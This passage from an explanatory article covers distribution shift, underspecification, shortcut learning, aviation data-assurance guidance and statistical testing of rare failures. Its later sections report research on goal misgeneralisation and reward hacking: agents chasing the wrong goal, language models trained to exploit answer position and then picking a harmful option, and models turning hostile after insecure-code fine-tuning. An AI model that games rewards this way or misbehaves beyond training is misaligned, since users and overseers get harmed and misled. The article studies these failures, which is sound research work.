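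An ordinary rise in error rates, such as when night scenes are simply harder, affects the detectors from every seed by about the same amount. D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training distribution. They cite a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could carry information missing from the rest of the photograph, so the most accurate network on such photographs had to use them. With underspecification, a network that works in deployment can score just as well in training as one that doesn't.

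### Same data, different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary images, on altered copies of those images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
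| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The fall in average accuracy is the usual effect of distribution shift, but the spread between seeds indicates underspecification. On pixelated images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large as on ordinary images. With that much spread, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically differ by about 11 points. The correlations between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on the altered ones were too weak to distinguish from zero, so the ordinary test scores could not be used to pick the networks that would do well on altered images.

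Pretraining didn't remove the problem. A larger network, pretrained on about 300 million other images, was 86.2% accurate on ordinary images. The standard deviation between runs was again 0.1 points on those images, but it was 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

The clinical example is a network that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients, and the researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. They were concerned that the network might rely on hospital routine as well as physiology. Most patients have a routine blood test in the morning, so a test at another hour can mean that a doctor is worried. Kidney injury occurred in 2.2% to 2.4% of records at every time of day. Among records with a new measurement of creatinine, the blood marker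 doctors use to diagnose the injury, the rate was 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% after.

To measure this reliance, the researchers moved the test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. A network that used only physiology should have changed its predictions very little. Before these changes, the best and worst versions differed by 1.1 to 1.2 points in each quarter of the day, on a 100-point measure that combines how many cases a network catches with how many of its alerts are right. After both changes, they differed by 1.6 to 2.0 points.

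That spread is modest, but individual decisions varied much more. Two networks that differed only in their seeds had scored within 0.3 points of each other in every quarter of the day. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon, one network raised 394 new alerts and the other raised 764, with only 103 in common. A hospital would have had no reason to expect this from the networks' usual scores.

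### Two cues that always agree

Suppose that every obstacle in the detector's training images was on a street lined with buildings, and that every clear road ran through open country. The network could then recognise obstacles by their shape or by the background. Let s be 1 if the image contains the outline of an obstacle and −1 if it doesn't. Let b be 1 for buildings and −1 for open country, and let y be 1 for the label "obstacle" and −1 for "clear". On every training image

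s = b = y

The shape rule outputs s and the background rule outputs b. Neither makes any errors on the 10,000 training images or the 2,000 held-out ones. But given an image of an overturned lorry on a country road, the shape rule outputs "obstacle" and the background rule outputs "clear".

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives a similar example. Most photographs of birds show them in natural surroundings, so a network could label the photographs by the bird or by the surroundings, and the data don't show which the task requires. People have to decide which features the network should use from their knowledge of the task, and the right features vary between tasks. For example, colour may mislead a network that recognises animals but is useful evidence for one that recognises traffic signs.

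More images of the same kind cannot separate the two rules. Suppose an engineer starts with even odds between them and assumes that 1% of labels are wrong. When the cues agree, both rules give the label the same probability, so the odds stay even no matter how many such images the engineer adds. If an image shows a lorry on a country road and has the label "obstacle", the shape rule gives that label a probability of 99% and the background rule gives it 1%. One such image multiplies the odds in favour of the shape rule by 99, and three bring them to nearly a million to one.

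The rarer such conflicts are, the more images the company has to collect to find them. If a share q of independent images have conflicting cues, the company needs about 6.3/q images for a 95% chance of getting at least three with conflicting cues.

| Frequency of conflicts | Expected number in 10,000 images | Images for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6,300 |
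| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63,000 |
| Never | 0 | No number is enough |

The makers could instead photograph obstacles on country roads, which would take far fewer images. Three would probably not be enough, because the odds calculation covers only two rules, and a network with a million weights could learn a third, which follows the background rule except on three memorised images.

### Why the easier cue tends to win

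Since both rules fit the data, the answer on the country road depends on how gradient descent divides the work between the cues. A linear model shows one way this happens. Buildings fill much more of an image than a distant box on the road, so suppose the background cue reaches the model k times as strongly as the shape cue. The model's score, positive for "obstacle", is

score = u·s + v·(k·b)

where u and v are the weights. Because s and b are equal on every training image, each gradient step changes v by k times as much as u. If both start at zero, v is always k·u, and the score is u·(s + k²·b). With k = 3, the background has nine times the influence of the shape. For the lorry on the country road, s is 1 and b is −1, so the score is −8u and the model answers "clear". Further training on the same kind of image makes u larger but leaves the ratio at nine.

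Deep networks are more complicated, but they also tend to pick up some cues more easily than others. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. They call the result shortcut learning when the easy cue works on the training distribution but fails elsewhere.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once a model fits most of the training images with an easy cue, such as the background, little drives it to learn a harder one, such as shape. The size of the slope of the loss on an image equals the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, so if the background alone lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the pressure to learn about shape becomes 500 times weaker.

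A few images with conflicting cues would push the other way, but like other rare cases, they have little influence until late in training.

### Possible remedies

Averaging the predictions of networks trained from different random seeds helps when their errors differ. D'Amour and colleagues found that averaging raised accuracy on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones the average of all 50 networks never beat the best single network. If every seed produces a detector that relies on the background, their average will rely on it too.

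Deleting the time of day from the kidney data did not fully remove the cue, because other entries in the records reveal it. D'Amour and colleagues trained a new network without that input, and it scored as well as the old ones on ordinary test records, so the old ones had not needed the input. But the time could still be recovered from the new network's internal features with 85% accuracy.

Teney and colleagues train several networks at once and penalise them for responding to the same changes in the input. If one network's output depends on the background, the penalty pushes another toward a different feature, such as shape. A second penalty discourages the networks from relying on meaningless variations that natural images seldom contain, such as isolated pixels. All the resulting networks score well on held-out data, so somebody still has to choose among them using shifted data or knowledge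 of the task.

Training data from several environments can separate cues that are hard to tell apart in a single environment. Suppose the outline of an obstacle is hard to read in some images, so the shape rule is wrong on 8% of scenes in each of two cities. The background rule is wrong on 5% of scenes in the first city and 20% in the second. With data from the first city alone, the background rule looks better. With equal numbers of images from both cities, the background rule's error rate is 12.5%, so the shape rule looks better. The jump from 5% to 20% also suggests that the background is unreliable.

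In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method that favours cues whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. But in 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods for learning from several environments and found that carefully tuned ordinary training on the combined data did about as well as any of them. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than the method. If obstacles in every city the company visits appear only among buildings, neither the variety of cities nor the training method will help.

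An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label given the image, and can rely on any cue that identifies the label. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole image given the label, so it has to model the shape as well as the background. It then picks the label with the highest p(x | y)·p(y). For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Their method adds noise to an image, measures how well the model removes it under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error.

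They compared this with standard training on five tasks. The shifted test was either the worst-performing group or data from a new source:

| Task | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted test: standard | Shifted test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds against land or water | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
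| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on all five shifted tests, but it lost almost 11 points on the ordinary test for online comments. For blond hair, balancing the classes alone reached 68.9% on the worst group, nearly as good as the generative classifier. Worst-group training with strong weight decay reached 86.7% in the earlier experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, but it needed group labels, which the generative method doesn't. The generative models also had different architectures from the standard ones, so the training objective may not explain all the gains.

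The method is slow for a moving car, since each image takes several passes through the network for every possible label. It also can't tell whether shape or background should determine the label if the two agree on every training image. A lorry on a country road is then extremely improbable under both labels, and the answer is whichever label happens to give the image a higher probability.

### From cues to goals

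In reinforcement learning, a network acts as an agent that chooses actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Even if the reward is correct in every training situation, it can be consistent with more than one goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the coin was placed at random, the agent generally ignored it and kept running to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had called for the same behavior on every training level, just as shape and background go together in the detector's images.

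Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. If the agent falls into a pit or gets stuck instead, that is a failure of capability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general proof that training in an environment that fits two goals can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

The share of coins collected can hide the failure, because the coin is often in the agent's way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a character that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

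It is debatable whether such an agent has a goal or only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, so an agent has one if its actions fit the pursuit of some reward better than they fit an unoptimised policy. They also considered that the agent might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further tests favoured the goal of moving right.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze task in which the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on the location unless the cheese appeared over quite a large region in training. In another maze, they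 trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) relates the risk to how rarely the two goals conflict in training. The paper scales the total reward in a level to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training may return any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best. If the goals conflict in at most a fraction ε of the training levels, training can return an agent that always pursues the wrong goal. With ε = 0.02, for example, it could return an agent that ignores the cheese if the cheese was away from the corner in up to 2% of mazes. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such an agent, and in CoinRun 2% was already enough to make a large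 difference.

They propose training on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward is far below the best attainable there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is far from the corner, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep generating such levels. With ideal optimisation, the trained agent comes within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels. In the researchers' grid-world experiments, agents trained with current methods of this kind misgeneralised less often than agents trained the ordinary way, but some still did. These methods also require a simulator that can generate the conflicting levels and a reward that is correct in them.

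### Language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment closely resembling CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained ten language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all correct, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by choosing A. The test used 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

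After training with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 67% accurate and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the correct answer always at A, it was 26% accurate, about the same as guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. The larger Llama 3.1-8B was 82% accurate after training with shuffled answers and 31% accurate after training with the answer always at A.

Some models had kept the ability to solve the problems. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. According to a second language model used as a judge, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option on 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put the figure at 19%, so the true frequency is uncertain. The order of training may have contributed, because the models learned to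 give a letter alone before they learned to write out their reasoning first. The habit of choosing A could therefore have formed before the reasoning had any effect on the choice.

Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn the shortcut. The training method compares several answers to the same question and strengthens those with above-average reward, so a model that already answers correctly every time is not pushed toward A. This can only partly explain the result, because Llama 3.1-8B was also good at the problems and still learned the shortcut.

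The preference for option A also appeared on other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average after biased training and 27% after shuffled training. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by honest work and by killing people. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first order might have concluded that training had changed the model's values, when it had changed only a preference for a position. Both tests are small, and the second has only one question.

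Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Many recovered on the mathematics test, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on the other subjects. Retesting only on the training task can therefore overstate how much of the bias the extra training removed.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. One explanation is that the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act against the user". A control experiment supports this explanation, because the effect disappeared when the prompts asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

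Training can also fail to carry over from one prompt to another that asks for the same thing. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model with this weakness. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to respond to science questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt was labeled A and declined when it was labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model used each name about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labeled A, and rewarded only correct answers.

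The model now almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on prompts with the label A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with the label B. Training had changed which of two existing behaviours appeared. The fall can't be due to lost ability, because the questions were identical and the original Gemma model had answered 65% of them correctly. The same pattern occurred in three other models, and when two different collections of questions replaced the artificial labels. Barzdukas and colleagues built both behaviours into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates such a split.

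## How to show that a training set represents the operating environment

The detector's makers need evidence, before they sell it, that their training images match the roads where customers will drive. Engineers often use "representative" for either of two properties of a data set, and the two can conflict.

MLEAP, a research project that the EU funded from 2022 to 2024, looked for ways to show that machine learning is safe enough for aviation. In July 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency presented the project's closing slides (EASA, 2024), which define a data set as representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in actual use. The slides define a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

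A representative sample of 10,000 images for the detector would contain about 3,000 night scenes and, on average, one overturned lorry. Suppose the makers decide that a complete set needs 100 overturned lorries by day and 100 by night. Those 200 images would make up 2% of the sample, 200 times the share of real scenes that contain an overturned lorry. If overturned lorries appear in the same share of day and night scenes, the makers would need about 3.3 million images to get 100 at night in a representative sample.

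The MLEAP researchers found the same trade-off in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their data came from official look-up tables with about 600 million possible inputs, so they could treat the data set as complete. But one answer, "clear of conflict", was heavily overrepresented, and the number of table entries for a situation doesn't show how often aircraft encounter it.

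Adding rare cases to a sample makes it less representative of the operating environment. The makers can ease this conflict by training on the enriched sample and estimating average error on a representative one. They could also test on an enriched sample and use importance weights to correct for the added cases.

### When matching the deployment distribution hurts

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proved that training on a distribution other than the deployment distribution can give better results in deployment, even when the learner uses the best efficient method for each training distribution. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe they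 do, but nobody has proved it.

The task is to learn a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. A secret key, also n bits long, selects the function from a known family. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key, no efficient learner can distinguish the outputs from random bits. Pérez-Guijarro changes the function on n special inputs so that the output for each one is a bit of the key.

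Suppose n = 100 and all 2^100 inputs are equally likely in deployment. A million training examples drawn from this distribution have less than a 1 in 10^22 chance of including even one of the 100 special inputs, so an efficient learner does little better than guessing. If the training examples come only from the special inputs, the learner needs about 520 of them, on average, to recover the whole key, and it can then answer correctly on every input.

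About 7,200 examples from the deployment distribution contain enough information to identify, with 95% confidence, a function with an error rate below 1%. The difficulty is computational, because the learner might have to try around 10^30 keys to find that function.

The theorem shows that a training set can match deployment perfectly and still be a poor one to learn from. It does not show that an unrepresentative sample would be better for road images, because the learner has to know in advance that the special inputs contain the key, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist. Even if the makers trained on an unrepresentative sample, they would need to know how often different inputs occur in deployment to estimate the average error.

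### Stating where the system is meant to work

A training set can be judged complete only against a list of the conditions it must cover. Safety engineers call this list an operational design domain. The detector's list might include paved roads in named countries, day and night, rain up to a stated intensity and speeds up to 110 km/h, but exclude snow.

EASA explains how to draw up such a list in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Developers start with the operating conditions for the whole system and refine them for the part that learns. They add parameters that affect its sensors, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration for a camera. The range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, the detector's maximum speed might be lower at night. Developers sometimes make a range wider than the system needs, because training on images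 slightly darker than any it will receive in use may improve performance at the edge of the range. Experts then review the list for errors and gaps.

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) notes that the agency specifies certain properties of these domains but gives no guidance on the format or methodology for defining them. Developers must therefore work out much of the method themselves.

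The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, sets the objective that training data be representative enough for the system to meet its safety requirements. It also calls for coverage of every operating scenario and for evidence that performance on test data is not much worse than on training data. Comparing the two can reveal overfitting, but it would not reveal the detector's problem at night if both sets of images came from the camera cars.

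### Measuring coverage

One method in EASA's paper divides the range of each parameter into intervals and counts the images in every combination. Eight parameters with five intervals each give 390,625 combinations, so 10,000 images would leave at least 97% of them empty. Checking every pair of parameters instead requires only 700 counts, but it can miss an empty combination of three conditions, such as an unlit road in heavy rain at high speed.

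A related method searches for the most general combinations of conditions that are missing from the data. If the data contain no images of fog at night, the method lists that gap once instead of repeating it for every speed and road type.

The makers can check representativeness by comparing how often each listed condition occurs in the sample and in use. A chi-square test would reject the camera cars' images, because 100 night scenes is about 63 standard deviations below the expected 3,000. But if the list omits street lighting, a sample with 3,000 night scenes would pass even if all of them were on lit streets.

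Comparing listed parameters may be too shallow for images. For example, EASA's paper notes that nobody can codify every possible background. The paper also describes a more general check, a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. Developers can test this function without labelling the images, but they need examples of unsuitable data to confirm that it gives them a low probability.

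EASA's MLEAP researchers discussed more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 for testing. They concluded that each combination of task and data set needs its own method. Adding altered copies of photographs to a data set of aircraft damage made the data denser, which they interpreted as greater completeness, but the data also covered a smaller area on their plots, which they interpreted as lower representativeness. The network's internal activity hardly changed, which suggested that it had learned nothing from the copies.

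### Keeping the test data independent

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of autonomous flight software, designed a wider process for assuring neural networks. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA and Daedalean added steps for data and training in the middle, which turned the V into a W. One of these steps is an independent check that the developers used the data correctly.

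For safety-related systems, EASA requires a test set that shares no data points with the training or validation sets. This is a minimum, because consecutive frames from one drive count as different data points and could be split between the sets. The detector's makers should put all the frames from a drive, and preferably all those from a city, in either the training set or the test set.

A test set from the same source as the training set can give a misleading result. An Airbus speech recogniser in the MLEAP project, trained on air traffic control recordings from a few French airports, did very well on Airbus's own recordings but poorly on public recordings from other sources. The researchers suspected that it had overfitted to the original airports, microphones or background noise.

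Repeated use also weakens a test set. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second project with Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on the same test set may invalidate its guarantees unless developers carefully control the process. If the detector fails and its makers change the training data in response, they may need a new test set.

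### The agency's view of generalisation bounds

EASA's concept paper asks developers for numerical bounds on the generalisation gap. For a class of VC dimension v, n training examples and failure probability δ, it gives the example

gap < √((v·ln(2n/v) + ln(1/δ))/n)

With 10,000 images, δ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, the bound is 55 percentage points. The agency concluded that bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

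MLEAP did not change that conclusion. Its researchers tried more than a dozen bounds and found tight ones only for small networks with a lot of data. They said the bounds do not give enough of a guarantee to rely on. The EASA staff who reviewed the results judged the bounds unsatisfactory, even on the project's simple test problems. They also said generalisation is key to using AI in more critical aviation systems.

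For now, the agency lets developers take their bounds from the test set. These bounds do not depend on the network's size, but they require a large test set.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data for high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", but it does require developers to consider the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

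These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act applies to cars and aircraft indirectly, because the EU must take these requirements into account when it makes rules for those sectors. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

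### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the makers want to show that the detector triggers emergency braking on an empty road in fewer than one scene in a million. If it does so with probability p in each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, they can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies

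(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the makers need three million tests without a failure. (Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion.)

A detector that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of one in a million, has only a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. With a rate of one in ten million, it has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the makers need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same claim.

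The approximation is poor for very small samples. In MLEAP's aircraft damage data, only three test images showed lightning strikes. Even if a network got all three right, its true failure rate on such images could be as high as 63%.

The bound also holds only for scenes distributed like the test scenes. Three million scenes from the camera cars would include about 30,000 at night. If the detector never brakes wrongly in any of them, its failure rate at night could be as high as one in 10,000. With 30% of customers' scenes at night, the overall rate could be 30 in a million, 30 times the target.

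### Would a perfect match be enough?

AI alignment researchers have debated how much it would help if training data perfectly matched deployment. Suppose a model learns from human answers to N questions and then answers 10N more, with all the questions drawn at random from the same pool. Some researchers consider this the manageable case, because neural networks usually do well on new samples from their training distribution and developers can keep adding training samples until the average answer is good enough.

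Others object that a finite sample cannot exclude rare bad behaviour. A model that gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N) has a 90% chance of giving none over N training questions. It has a 63% chance of giving at least one over 10N deployment questions, even if it cannot distinguish training from deployment. After N clean answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/N on the rate of catastrophic answers, which is 30 times this model's rate.

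Researchers on the first side accept that matched samples guarantee only average quality. They expect developers to need other methods for rare failures, such as adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on them. They still value the match because without it a model might not do well even on average.

Both sides accept the arithmetic but dispute how much of the problem is left and how likely training is to produce such a model. Gradient descent neither rewards nor penalises a catastrophic answer that never occurs in training. An ordinary detector that misses overturned lorries poses the same statistical problem, though it has no hidden intention.

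### Stress tests

Testing rare conditions on purpose takes far fewer tests than waiting for them to occur. Suppose the makers show the detector 3,000 independent scenes with overturned lorries and it detects every one. The rule of three puts its miss rate on such scenes below one in 1,000. Since one scene in 10,000 contains an overturned lorry, these misses would occur in fewer than one scene in ten million. The makers would need about 30 million ordinary scenes to show the same thing.

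This calculation assumes that the 3,000 scenes are a random sample of real accidents, not repeated photographs of a few lorries on a test track. Stress tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. MLEAP's work on speech recognition found that changing the speed of recordings was not enough to assess robustness, and that disturbances more specific to air traffic control were needed.

Formal methods try to prove that a network's answer stays the same under every small change of a given kind to its input, instead of testing a finite set of changes. MLEAP's researchers applied two such methods to a network that detects craters, using 1,312 images. When every pixel could change by one brightness level, one method proved the answer stable for 1,129 images and the other for 1,212. With changes of up to two levels, the numbers fell to 72 and 157. The researchers could not tell whether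 the network was that fragile or the methods were too weak to prove that it was stable.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

Testers can also use near misses to estimate the rate of failures they have not seen. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed giving each test input a risk score that measures how close the system came to failing. They fit a straight line to the highest scores and extend it:

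ln S(t) ≈ a·t + b

S(t) is the share of inputs that score above t, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept.

Suppose the detector triggers emergency braking when its score on an empty road exceeds 10. In a test on 10,000 scenes, one scene in 100 scored above 4, one in 1,000 above 6 and one in 10,000 above 8. Each increase of 2 in the threshold makes exceeding it ten times rarer. If this trend continues, one scene in 100,000 will score above 10.

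Suppose the shadow of a certain type of bridge always triggers braking and appears in one scene in 50,000. The true failure rate is then three in 100,000, three times the forecast. A test set of 10,000 scenes has an 82% chance of containing no such shadow, and this failure can't be predicted from the other scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found this kind of error when they tested eleven language models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on real user prompts marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

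The method needs a tail that stays close to a straight line and a test set that includes the kinds of input with the highest deployment scores. A forecaster cannot learn about rare inputs from common ones that carry no information about them, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set, then fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast error.

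Fine-tuning cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial tasks, in which an agent avoided traps and a language model guarded a password. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. But fine-tuning can't use a kind of failure that even the large set lacks.

### Watching for shift

After release, developers monitor whether the inputs still resemble those they planned for. Cima and colleagues call a match between the two a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. EASA asks developers to plan for detecting inputs outside the expected distribution and for recording data during operation.

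A change in the mix of scenes is easy to detect if the detector's makers monitor the share of night scenes. If customers drove at night as rarely as the camera cars did, the makers would expect one night scene in 100 independent scenes, but they would find about 30. A monitor that only flags inputs outside the operational design domain would miss the change, because the domain includes night driving.

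Individual unusual inputs are harder to detect. Suppose 100 scenes in a million contain an overturned lorry, and a monitor flags 99% of these scenes and 1% of all others. It would flag about 99 scenes with an overturned lorry and 10,000 without, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be for an overturned lorry. If the car braked hard at every alarm, the monitor would cause more danger than it prevented. A monitor that relies on the network's own confidence can also miss errors, because networks are often confident on unfamiliar inputs. No monitor of the images could detect concept shift, such as the new rule about plastic bags.

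### Releasing in stages and retraining

A limited release provides test cases from real customers. If 100 cars each meet 1,000 separate scenes a day, they meet three million in 30 days. If there is no false emergency braking in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one per million scenes for those drivers and conditions. A release in July would provide no evidence about winter, and the first customers may drive on different roads from later ones.

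The makers also have to find out about the failures. If drivers report only one false braking in five, a month without reports shows only that the rate is below one in 200,000. Drivers may never notice a missed obstacle that the car happens to pass safely. A limited release still exposes some people to a dangerous failure, though fewer than a full release would.

The makers can then retrain the detector on customers' images, which would supply the night scenes that the original sample lacked. If they keep only the images that drivers report or a monitor flags, the new sample will still lack failures that neither the drivers nor the monitor notice. Retraining also produces a different network. D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data to predict kidney injury can raise largely different alerts, so three million clean tests of the old detector do not establish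 the failure rate of the new one. EASA's guidance excludes systems that keep learning in operation, and the agency does not currently accept them, so an aircraft developer who wants to use new data has to train a new version and verify it before release.
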